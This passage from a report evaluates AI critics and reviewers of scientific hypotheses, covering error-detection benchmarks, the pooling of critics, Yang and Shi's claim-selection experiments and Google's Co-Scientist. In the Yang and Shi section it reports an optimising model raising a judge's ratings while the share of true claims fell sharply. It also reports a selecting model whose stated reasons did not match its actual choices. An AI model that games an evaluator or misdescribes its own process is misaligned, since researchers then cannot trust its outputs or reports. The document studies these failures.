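| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
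| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| SKEPTHICAL | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

With the same one-sentence prompt, the best and worst of the three models were about 50 points apart in both fields. The choice of model made a larger difference than any change of prompt or tools. Two small open models trained to review papers detected less than 3% of the errors, so specialised training does not guarantee that a critic will find mistakes.

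An elaborate system may beat a one-sentence prompt and still be unnecessary, because a somewhat longer prompt may do as well. SKEPTHICAL sends a paper through four specialist modules and takes about 24 minutes, whereas a single model call takes a minute or two. It beat GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt by 10 points in astrophysics. But when Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error, it detected 69% of errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, which is statistically indistinguishable from SKEPTHICAL. However, the judges called 17% of GPT-5.5's astrophysics objections false with the 471-word prompt, compared with 3% with the long prompt.

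Access to tools helped Claude Code only when it used them. With the one-sentence prompt, it read the paper and replied without running any code, and it did worse than a single call to the same model. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts for the astrophysics papers, and its detection rate on those papers was 12 points higher for errors in numbers and 16 points higher for errors in mathematics than that of a single call with the same prompt. Tools made no significant difference in machine learning, where the papers had fewer equations and numbers to check.

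Claude Code could also download cited papers but never did. SKEPTHICAL has to retrieve them, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while the next best system in the table found 27%. It had no similar lead in machine learning, probably because the models' training already covered that literature well. New hypotheses often depend on work that a model's training didn't cover well, so a critic should have to open the sources it relies on.

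Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, the judges called 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. Some of these verdicts may be wrong because they came from SKEPTHICAL's unchecked module. Even so, a judge should ask for a calculation that a program can repeat before accepting a mathematical objection.

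Nguyen and colleagues also tested OpenAIReview, which reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, against a single prompt to the same model. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview detected 71.6% of the planted errors in 24 papers, compared with 59.8% for the single prompt. Nearly all the gain was in errors of reasoning, claims and experimental design, which can depend on distant parts of a paper. For small changes to formulas, OpenAIReview detected 47% and the single prompt 46%.

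Two other systems in that study did worse than a single prompt, partly because they report only their five to ten most important comments. Reporting fewer comments tends to lower the detection rate, even though a judge with little time may prefer a short list.

### Errors of omission

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether review systems could find them. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, and a commercial reviewer called Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. In one paper, he removed the details of the preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis) and the statement that the paper reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system raised the possibility that some were unreported.

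Omissions matter most for selection effects, because a selection effect may leave no false sentence for a critic to find. If a generator tries 20 analyses and reports only the one that worked, every number in its write-up can be correct. In the earlier registry example, a critic can't tell from the registry alone that thousands of people without either trait are missing. A critic that only compares statements with one another can miss both problems and then pass the hypothesis as error-free. The only errors missed by ARGUS, the climate-policy auditor, were also deletions.

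A critic can look for omissions with a list of facts every write-up should contain: how cases entered the data, who dropped out, which measures the researchers took, which exclusions they considered and how many analyses they ran. For each item, the critic either quotes the passage that covers it or records that it found none. In an automated loop, a program can also compare the write-up with the log and list any analyses the write-up omits. For hypotheses from outside the loop, a missing item is a reason to ask the researchers for it.

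To test this ability, the builder should delete the statement from one copy of a paper, keep it in another, and credit the critic only if it objects to the first and not to the second. A critic that raises unreported measures as an objection to every paper would catch Litvak's deletion, but it would also raise them against a paper that already addresses the issue.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and detected 71 planted errors. If each detection took one comment, the other 441 comments were about something else. Litvak didn't measure false flags, so we don't know how many of those were right. He also only spot-checked the planted errors and the matching of comments to errors. The 71% detection rate therefore shows that GPT-5.5 can find many errors when it makes many comments, but not that a judge could pick out the comments that identify them.

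### People's verdicts on real objections

Having people judge a critic's objections to real papers avoids the artificiality of planted errors. Bianchi and colleagues checked all 316 mistakes that the GPT-5 checker had reported in 60 of their machine-learning papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Some were serious, such as a mistake in probability theory that invalidated three of one paper's four main theoretical results. False alarms often came from unusual notation or faulty text conversion, such as a square root sign lost from a formula.

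The 83.2% figure applies only to papers in which the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake, because Bianchi and colleagues sampled no others. They also verified the reported mistakes themselves. They considered only 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, so about 27% of the reports were both correct and important. To measure how many errors the checker missed, they planted 90 in five papers that team members had helped write, and the checker found 60% of them.

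For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from agents built on three models. The scientists judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. The figure was 92% for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper and 79% for the one they rated worst.

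The scientists rated the models' correct criticisms as more significant than the best human reviewer's. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human's. But the models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. That probably raised the models' averages, because a reviewer who can make only five points will leave out the weakest.

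These verdicts are uncertain. When two scientists assessed the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they called most criticisms correct. An expert who calls an objection false may therefore be wrong, so a builder should get at least two opinions before using such labels to train or reject a critic.

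About a quarter of the agents' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. A test that counts such criticisms as false would therefore be wrong about most of them.

The number of objections a critic raises is a poor measure of a paper's quality. Nguyen and colleagues found that OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 22 comments on weaker papers, such as rejected ones, but still averaged 16 on papers with many citations, awards or high review scores. A loop that rejected a hypothesis after any objection would therefore reject nearly every hypothesis.

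### Pooling several critics

If one critic misses many flaws, a builder can add more critics. Suppose each of three critics detects 60% of real flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound claims, and their errors are independent. All three miss a flaw with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so together they detect about 94% of flaws. But all three pass a sound claim with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so together they wrongly flag about 27% of sound claims.

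| Rule | Flawed claims flagged | Sound claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One critic alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any of the three objects | 94% | 27% |
| At least two object | 65% | 3% |
| All three object | 22% | 0.1% |

Pooling the critics makes a pass more informative and an objection less informative. If every flaw makes the claim false, passing one critic multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and passing all three multiplies them by 0.729/0.064, or about 11. An objection from one critic is six times as likely for a flawed claim as for a sound one, but an objection from at least one of the three is only about 3.5 times as likely. Requiring two critics to object catches more flaws than a single critic does and rejects fewer sound claims, though it misses far more flaws than pooling does.

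Real critics aren't independent because, as discussed earlier, models make some of the same mistakes. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran in OpenAIReview each detected between 33% and 72% of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, together they would have detected more than 99%, but they detected 83%. Some of the remaining 17% may not be blind spots, because a similar share of the planted errors in the hand-checked sample were invalid or ambiguous.

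Kim and colleagues found the same limit. One AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that human reviewers had made, and three made 46%. If the three had been independent, they would have made 61%. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of the comparisons, while two human reviewers did so in about 3%.

If two critics each miss 40% of flaws, the probability that both miss a given flaw is 0.16 + 0.24r, where r is the correlation between their detections. Together they detect 84% of flaws if r is 0, 72% if it is 0.5 and 60% if it is 1. Zubeldia and colleagues compared reviewers in astrophysics across all types of error and measured correlations from 0.2 to 0.54.

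Adding more critics doesn't help find flaws that all of them miss. Suppose 20% of flaws are omissions that no critic detects, and each critic independently detects 75% of the rest. One critic then detects 60% of all flaws and three together detect 79%, but no number of critics can detect more than 80%.

If false flags are correlated, for example because an unusual notation misleads all three critics on the same claims, pooling the critics wrongly flags 10% of sound claims instead of 27%. But requiring two critics to agree no longer helps, because all three make the same mistake. Pooling works worst when critics miss the same flaws but raise different false objections. In the example with omissions, the pooled critics would then detect 79% of flaws and wrongly flag 27% of sound claims.

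A builder should therefore choose a second critic by how many errors it catches that the first missed, and by how many additional sound claims it wrongly flags. Running the same model again may help little. When Litvak ran each general model three times, the repetitions found no additional errors. Critics that work differently are more promising. SKEPTHICAL, which has to open cited papers, and Claude Code, which wrote its own scripts, had almost uncorrelated detections on citations and numbers.

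Even when critics are independent, adding more soon does more harm than good. In the example where each critic catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, the second critic raises detection by 24 percentage points and false flags by 9. The fourth raises detection by about 4 points and false flags by about 7. Unless a judge can remove most false flags, a builder who has three good critics would do better to improve the judge than to add a fourth critic.

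## Whether criticism makes machine-proposed hypotheses more reliable

A critic can find most of the errors planted to test it without making the hypotheses more reliable. The errors it finds may not affect the conclusion, or the generator may not revise its hypotheses in response. To learn whether a critic helps, a builder has to run the same generator with and without it and compare how many of the resulting hypotheses are true.

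To test whether a critic makes hypotheses more reliable, the builder has to compare the system with and without it, using the same number of model calls, because the version without a critic could use the extra calls to draft more hypotheses and keep the best. Both versions have to run many times, since the same model gives different output each time. The score has to come from something that neither the generator nor the critic can influence, such as an experiment whose result isn't in their training data. A model's rating doesn't qualify, because criticism can make a hypothesis more persuasive without making it true. The builder should also count the true hypotheses that the critic rejects, because a critic that passes only the safest ones will look accurate while discarding most discoveries.

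Nobody seems to have run this comparison in full for scientific hypotheses. The table ranks the existing kinds of evidence by how close they come to it.

| Evidence | Can the system influence the score? | Does it isolate the critic? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked against complete tables of results | No | Partly, if only one step changes |
| Questions with known answers | No, unless the model remembers the answers | Partly, if only one step changes |
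| Laboratory tests of hypotheses that experts chose | No | No, because the experts also filter |
| Experts' ratings of novelty or impact | Yes, by being persuasive | No |
| Ratings by the system's own models | Yes | No |

### Claims that a program can check exactly

The closest evidence comes from *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026), in which models proposed claims about two public collections of machine-learning results. One collection, NAS-Bench-201, records how accurately 15,625 versions of a small neural network classify three sets of images. The versions differ in which of five operations each of their six connections carries. A typical claim is that putting a certain operation on connection 2 improves accuracy less when connection 0 is missing.

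A program can check such a claim by averaging over thousands of networks. The claim counts as true if the difference goes in the stated direction and is at least 2 percentage points on all three sets of images. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 meet this standard. The other collection, HPOBench, covers 30,000 settings of a simple network, and 41 of its 296 possible claims are true.

When Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten claims about NAS-Bench-201 in a single call, 79% of them were true on average. Yang and Shi compared this with a two-step procedure in which Sonnet drafted 30 claims and a separate call to the same model chose ten. The second call had to choose claims to which it assigned a probability of at least 55% but predicted that other models would assign less than 50%. On average, 83% of the chosen claims were true. The second call does part of a critic's job, since it reads the claims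 in a fresh session and drops those it rates too unlikely, but it sends no objections back to the generator.

The rule is meant to find claims that are surprising as well as true, so Yang and Shi also measured what they call excess truth. Two other Claude models rated every possible claim without seeing Sonnet's proposals. A formula then adjusted these ratings to match how often claims with similar ratings are true. If T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the adjusted rating, the excess truth of a run is the sum over its claims:

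R = Σ (T − π).

A true claim that the other models rated 30% likely adds 0.7 to R, and a false one that they rated 97% likely subtracts 0.97. The two-step procedure raised R by 1.77 per run of ten claims (p < 0.001).

### What the selection step added

For someone who only wants true hypotheses, the share of true claims matters more than R. About 75% of the claims in Sonnet's pools of 30 were true, slightly less than in its ordinary output. Choosing ten by the special rule raised this to 83%. In a control, the second call chose the ten claims it judged most likely to be true, and 82% of those were true. The special rule therefore produced more surprising claims than the control, but not noticeably more reliable ones.

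Yang and Shi tried similar procedures with GPT-6 Astra and drew its larger pool from four ordinary runs. The table shows the share of claims that were true.

| Procedure | Sonnet, NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra, NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra, HPOBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose ten claims | 79% | 69% | 90% |
| Larger pool, then a separate call keeps the ten likeliest | 82% | 70% | 96% |
| Larger pool, then a separate call keeps claims others would doubt | 83% | 73% | 82% |
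| Draft 40 and keep the ten likeliest, all in one call | not tested | 82% | 97% |

The special rule produced fewer true claims than ordinary generation on HPOBench. Keeping the most likely claims never did worse than ordinary generation, but it hardly helped when GPT-6 Astra's pool came from four separate runs on NAS-Bench-201. Those runs repeated many claims, so the pool of 40 contained only about 21 distinct ones. A single call for 40 claims produced about 37 distinct claims, and choosing from those worked much better.

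The single call also used about half as much text as the four runs and the selection combined. It had no separate critic, yet it did at least as well as any procedure that gave the selection to a separate call. A builder who wants to show that a critic is worth adding should therefore compare it with the single call, because ten unfiltered claims are too easy to beat.

Selection also discarded many true claims. Based on the averages for Sonnet's pools, the second call kept about 37% of the true claims and 23% of the false ones. Most of these losses were unavoidable because it could keep only ten claims, but the filter was also weak. Selection multiplied the odds that a claim was true by about 1.6, whereas acceptance by POPPER multiplied them by about 7 for the interleukin-2 hypotheses.

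### How far to trust the gain

The difference between 79% and 83% is small. When Yang and Shi repeated Sonnet's ordinary procedure three days later, 74% of the claims were true, so the rate can shift by five points without any change to the procedure. They ran their statistical tests on excess truth, where the two ordinary batches differed by much less than the gain.

The way Yang and Shi found the procedure also calls for caution. The model Claude Opus 5.5 redesigned the workflow over several rounds to raise the score, and one of two such attempts led to the two-step procedure. Yang and Shi selected it afterwards from 19 evaluations, then confirmed the gain in 24 new runs. They compared those runs with three control groups and describe the three comparisons as a single confirmation.

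Sonnet often repeated claims between runs, so only 93 of the 240 claims it kept were different. The 90% interval for the gain in excess truth is 1.30 to 2.25 if the claims are treated as fixed, and 0.38 to 3.30 if they are treated as a sample of the claims Sonnet might have made. The second kind of interval included zero when Yang and Shi measured surprise against Sonnet's own blind ratings instead of the other models'.

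The largest single contribution to the two-step procedure's gain came from leaving out the claim that a 3×3 convolution (an operation that combines neighbouring pixels) on connection 2 helps less when connection 0 is missing. Ordinary runs proposed this claim often, and its adjusted rating was 97%. The differences were 1.93, 2.73 and 2.57 points on the three sets of images. The claim counts as false only because the first difference is 0.07 points below the 2-point threshold, and most people would call it nearly right. Of the overall gain of 1.77 points, 1.04 came from surprising true claims and 0.73 from avoiding false ones, most of which were near misses like this.

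The selecting model, Sonnet, doesn't seem to have followed its instructions either. In separate blind ratings, it gave at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept, but to 45% of those it had dropped. It mentioned other models in only five of its 24 selection replies. Yang and Shi conclude that the step works for reasons they can't yet explain. A builder should measure what a critic's selections achieve and not rely on the critic's account of how it made them.

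Both collections are public, and the strongest models' blind ratings predicted very well which claims were true. The models may therefore have memorized some of the results or papers about them. Repeating the experiment on results that are not in any model's training data would show how much of the gain comes from memorization.

### What the critic role did

Yang and Shi also tested settings that added explicit criticism. One divided the work among a gap finder, an innovator and a critic, and another made the model challenge its own ideas. They predicted that these settings, along with others for literature search and selection, would change the number of surprising true claims by more than one per run. The result was inconclusive after 72 runs with Sonnet.

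The score they used at that stage was also faulty. The panel had stated only the probability that an effect would be higher under the given condition, and Yang and Shi treated the remainder as the probability that it would be lower. But the remainder also includes the probability of no difference, which the panel considered the most likely outcome. As a result, no true claim about a lower effect counted as surprising, although such claims made up 57% of the true claims about NAS-Bench-201. The mistake persisted through three rounds of preregistered tests, because preregistration fixes the analysis in advance but doesn't ensure that it is correct.

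They later rescored all 19 evaluations with corrected measures, and only two procedures beat ordinary generation on excess truth. One was the two-step selection, which has no critic. The other had a critic, but only 43% of its claims were true. Most of the evaluations had eight runs, enough to detect a difference of about two surprising true claims per run. A critic that turned one false claim in ten into a true one would probably have gone unnoticed. Any benefit from critics was therefore too small to appear in these small tests, but the experiments don't show that critics are useless.

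Claude Opus 5.5 produced the procedure whose claims were true only 43% of the time by redesigning the workflow to raise the novelty and quality ratings given by another call to the same model. The procedure used all three roles, told the model to negate common assumptions, and cut 20 drafts to ten. It also banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and those kinds are true more often than the rest. The table shows how the share of true claims changed.

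| Generator | NAS-Bench-201 | HPOBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79% to 43% | 81% to 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% to 28% | 90% to 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% to 26% | 90% to 35% |

Precision fell by 46% to 68%, while the judge's ratings rose wherever Yang and Shi compared them. On HPOBench, only 35% to 43% of claims of the kinds still allowed were true, compared with 80% to 96% of the same kinds from ordinary generation, so the ban doesn't explain the fall there.

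This result can't be attributed to the critic, because the procedure also differed from the one that did well in pool size, strategy and selection rule, and it came from a single attempt at optimisation. But including a critic didn't protect the system from a bad target. A controlled test would add a critic to the two-step procedure, keep everything else the same, and use enough runs to detect a change of one claim in ten.

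As a second judge, GPT-6 Astra gave the optimised claims lower marks for quality in all six comparisons, but higher marks for novelty. The higher novelty marks offset the lower quality marks, so the total hardly changed and didn't show the loss of quality. A score used to decide whether to accept a hypothesis as true should therefore leave out novelty.

### When a few experiments mislead

A critic can run tests as well as argue, so it matters whether models draw the right conclusions from results. Yang and Shi let models design 100 small experiments and read the outcomes before proposing their claims. On HPOBench, 95% of GPT-6 Astra's claims were true. The share was 90% when the outcomes were withheld and about 58% when they were shuffled among the experiments, so the model was evidently using the results.

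On NAS-Bench-201, seeing real results made the models' claims less reliable. The share of true claims fell from 79% to 45% for Sonnet and from 69% to 50% for GPT-6 Astra. Each experiment changes one network, but the claims are about averages over thousands of networks, and Sonnet often generalised from an unusual one. Only 24% of Sonnet's claims were true when its experiments contradicted the direction its blind rating favoured, compared with 56% when the two agreed.

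These models were generating claims, not criticising them, but a critic could make the reverse mistake and reject a true general claim because the few unusual cases it tested point the other way. Telling Sonnet that each result came from a single network didn't help significantly. Telling it to propose only claims that its own knowledge also supported raised the share of true claims from 44% to 60%, which was still below the 79% it achieved without any experiments.

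### How Co-Scientist criticises its hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist uses criticism on a much larger scale and on real scientific questions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that turn a scientist's research goal into a ranked list of hypotheses. All the agents in the study ran on Gemini 2.0, which is now several generations old.

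1. A generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts.
2. A reflection agent reviews them. A quick review without search discards those with obvious flaws, and a full review searches for relevant papers. A deeper review breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions, checks each one separately and decides whether a mistaken assumption is fatal. The agent can also imagine the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step to see where it might fail.
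3. A ranking agent holds a tournament. Every hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200, on the scale used for chess players, and gains or loses points in comparisons with others. The leading hypotheses meet in simulated debates of several turns, and the rest get a single quick comparison.
4. An evolution agent writes new hypotheses by repairing, combining or simplifying the leaders. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
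5. A meta-review agent summarises criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' prompts.

The reflection agent is the critic in this system, and the ranking agent is the judge. Scientists can add their own reviews or hypotheses at any point.

Gottweis and colleagues tested several parts of the system separately. They used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 200 research questions based on recent papers whose findings the system had to rediscover. They measured how well the review scores separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

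| What changed | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search for the reviewer | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Web search for the reviewer | Novelty score of already published ideas, out of 10 | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Web search for the reviewer | Correctness score of the same ideas, out of 10 | 7.4 | 8.46 |
| Guidance from the meta-review agent | AUC on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Guidance from the meta-review agent | AUC on the rediscovery questions | 0.521 | 0.597 |
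| Revision by the evolution agent | Right answers on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |

Search clearly helped the reviewer recognise published ideas, but it's less clear that it helped the reviewer recognise correct ones. Its correctness scores rose on published ideas that all counted as correct, and it could find the papers online. A reviewer that scored every idea more generously would have shown the same improvement. On GPQA, which includes wrong answers, search hardly changed the AUC.

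On questions resembling real research, the scores from an ordinary full review separated right hypotheses from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.521, barely better than chance. The labelling may partly explain this, since a hypothesis that differed from the published finding was counted as wrong but could still be true. With guidance from earlier reviews, the AUC rose to 0.597, which is still weak for filtering hypotheses.

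The evolution agent, which acts on criticism, raised the share of correct answers on GPQA by 4.5 points, but that is only six questions out of 134, and the 95% interval runs from 2 points worse to 11 points better. On the rediscovery questions, its average quality score rose from 4.7 to 5.6, and the interval for the gain runs from 0.05 to 1.7.

The debate prompt improved the judge more than the critic. Gottweis and colleagues compared this prompt with a simple request to say which of two ideas was better. With the debate prompt, the judge chose the right idea more often when both ideas had high ratings. The prompt also almost eliminated the judge's tendency to prefer whichever idea came second. With the older of the two models they tried, the debate prompt was no more accurate than the simple one on ordinary pairs.

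None of these comparisons removes the reflection agent and counts how many of the final hypotheses are true. They show that some additions improve a review or a ranking, but not whether the whole system would propose worse hypotheses without its critic.

### Why a rising Elo rating isn't evidence of truth

Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses for each of 203 research goals into ten groups by when the system had produced them. Later groups had higher ratings, both for the best hypothesis and for the average of the top ten, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

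An Elo rating measures only how well a hypothesis does against others in the same tournament. A hypothesis rated 100 points above a rival should win about 64% of their comparisons. Even if every hypothesis is false, one will finish first. If the same model generates the hypotheses and judges the debates, it may apply the same mistaken belief to both tasks, so hypotheses based on that belief could win repeatedly.

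The system also uses information from the tournament to generate new hypotheses. The evolution agent builds on the winners, and the meta-review agent summarises patterns from the debates for the other agents. Later hypotheses should therefore be better at winning debates, whether or not they are more often true. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system doesn't optimise the rating directly. But in Yang and Shi's experiment, a model's ratings of a workflow rose while most of the workflow's claims became false.

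On GPQA, answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is some evidence that the ratings reflect correctness, and it supports using the tournament to choose among answers to exam questions. But the model's training covers much of the knowledge that those questions require, and its judgment may not be as good on questions that science hasn't answered.

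Experts' opinions are more independent, but they are weak evidence here. The scientists who had written 11 of the research goals ranked the output of four systems without knowing which system had produced which output. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best. The average across four ranked systems is always 2.5, so with only 11 goals, chance could easily produce this result. The experts rated Co-Scientist's novelty at 3.64 out of 5 and its impact at 3.09, both higher than for the other systems. Neither rating measures whether a hypothesis is true, since a false hypothesis can be novel and would often have a large impact if it were true.

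### Why the laboratory results don't isolate the critic

A laboratory experiment is a much better test, because persuasive writing can't affect whether a drug kills cells. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. A second round was limited to drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against the disease. Experts chose three, and one inhibited the cells. In total, four of the eight drugs had the predicted effect.

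The results for KIRA6, the successful drug from the second round, can still be interpreted in different ways. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a line of non-cancerous cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750, so the drug inhibited the non-cancerous cells more strongly than these two. Binimetinib, which was effective in cells at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial of patients with advanced leukaemia. Gottweis and colleagues warn that success in cells doesn't guarantee success in patients.

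They also tested seven drug combinations in two leukaemia cell lines. The drugs worked better together than expected in five combinations in one line, but in only three in the other. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts chose three of the top-ranked targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.

These results show that the whole process, including the experts, can find hypotheses worth testing, but they don't show what the critic contributed. The generation agent might have proposed the successful drugs first, with the reviews making no difference. The oncologists might have picked equally good drugs from an unreviewed list, since they knew the disease and chose candidates with plausible mechanisms. There is also no figure for how many drugs from such a list would have inhibited these cells, so we can't tell whether four out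 of eight is good.

A separate rating exercise has the same problem. Cancer specialists gave high marks to 78 of the system's drug proposals, but another clinician had already removed proposals that looked implausible. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the high marks.

The result on antibiotic resistance depends less on expert selection. Researchers at Imperial College London had discovered that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. They hadn't yet published this, so Co-Scientist couldn't have looked it up, but it ranked the same explanation first when given little background information. However, this is one question, written by people who already knew the answer, and nobody reports how the generation agent would have done alone.

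To isolate the critic's effect, a laboratory would have to test hypotheses that the reflection agent rejected as well as those it approved. The experimenters shouldn't know which are which, and no expert should choose which ones to test. If 40% of the approved drugs worked and 10% of the rejected ones did, the critic would be adding information. The results for the rejected drugs would also show how many good ones the critic was discarding.

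### The cost in rejected true hypotheses

More than 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, which gives builders a reason to accept some drawbacks of using a critic. In *TRIAGE*, Xing proposes rejecting bad candidates earlier by trying to refute the hypothesis behind them. One agent nominates a drug target, a molecule in the body that a drug might act on. A second agent searches for evidence against the target, and a third simulates what would happen if a drug disturbed it. Xing's summary describes tests against the outcomes of past clinical trials but gives no error rates, so the design is promising but doesn't yet show that criticism works.

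Past trials are an attractive source of ground truth because the critic can't influence their outcomes. But models may remember well-known trials, and a critic that searches the literature may find reports of the outcome. A builder should therefore test the system on trials that ended after the model's training, and give it only papers from before each trial began. A trial can also fail because of a poor dose or badly chosen patients, even if the hypothesis about the target was right.

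High failure rates also make accuracy a misleading score. If 90% of targets fail, a critic that rejects every target is right 90% of the time. Suppose instead that a critic reviews 1,000 targets, of which 100 would succeed, and rejects 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. It passes 360 bad targets and 80 good ones, so the share of good targets rises from 10% to 18%, but it also rejects 20 good targets.

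POPPER's relevance checker is an example of this trade-off, although it criticises tests rather than hypotheses. On the interleukin-2 set, adding the checker cut the acceptance of false hypotheses from 34% to 8%, but also cut that of true ones from 90% to 58%. Among 1,000 hypotheses of which 100 are true, it would prevent about 232 false acceptances and lose about 32 true ones. The checker is worthwhile for a laboratory only if avoiding about seven false leads is worth more to it than finding one more true hypothesis. That may be the case for expensive animal studies but not for a cheap screen of cells.

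Few systems could supply figures on how often a critic catches the errors that matter most in observational research, or how often it rejects a real effect by mistake. Yang and Shi's tables contain every combination of settings, so they have no hidden confounders or missing cases for a critic to find. Experiments that add drugs to cells in a dish avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to take a drug. Ding and colleagues' survey of autonomous research agents found almost no independent auditing for confounds. Builders therefore have almost no such measurements for a claim like the one about vitamin D and depression.
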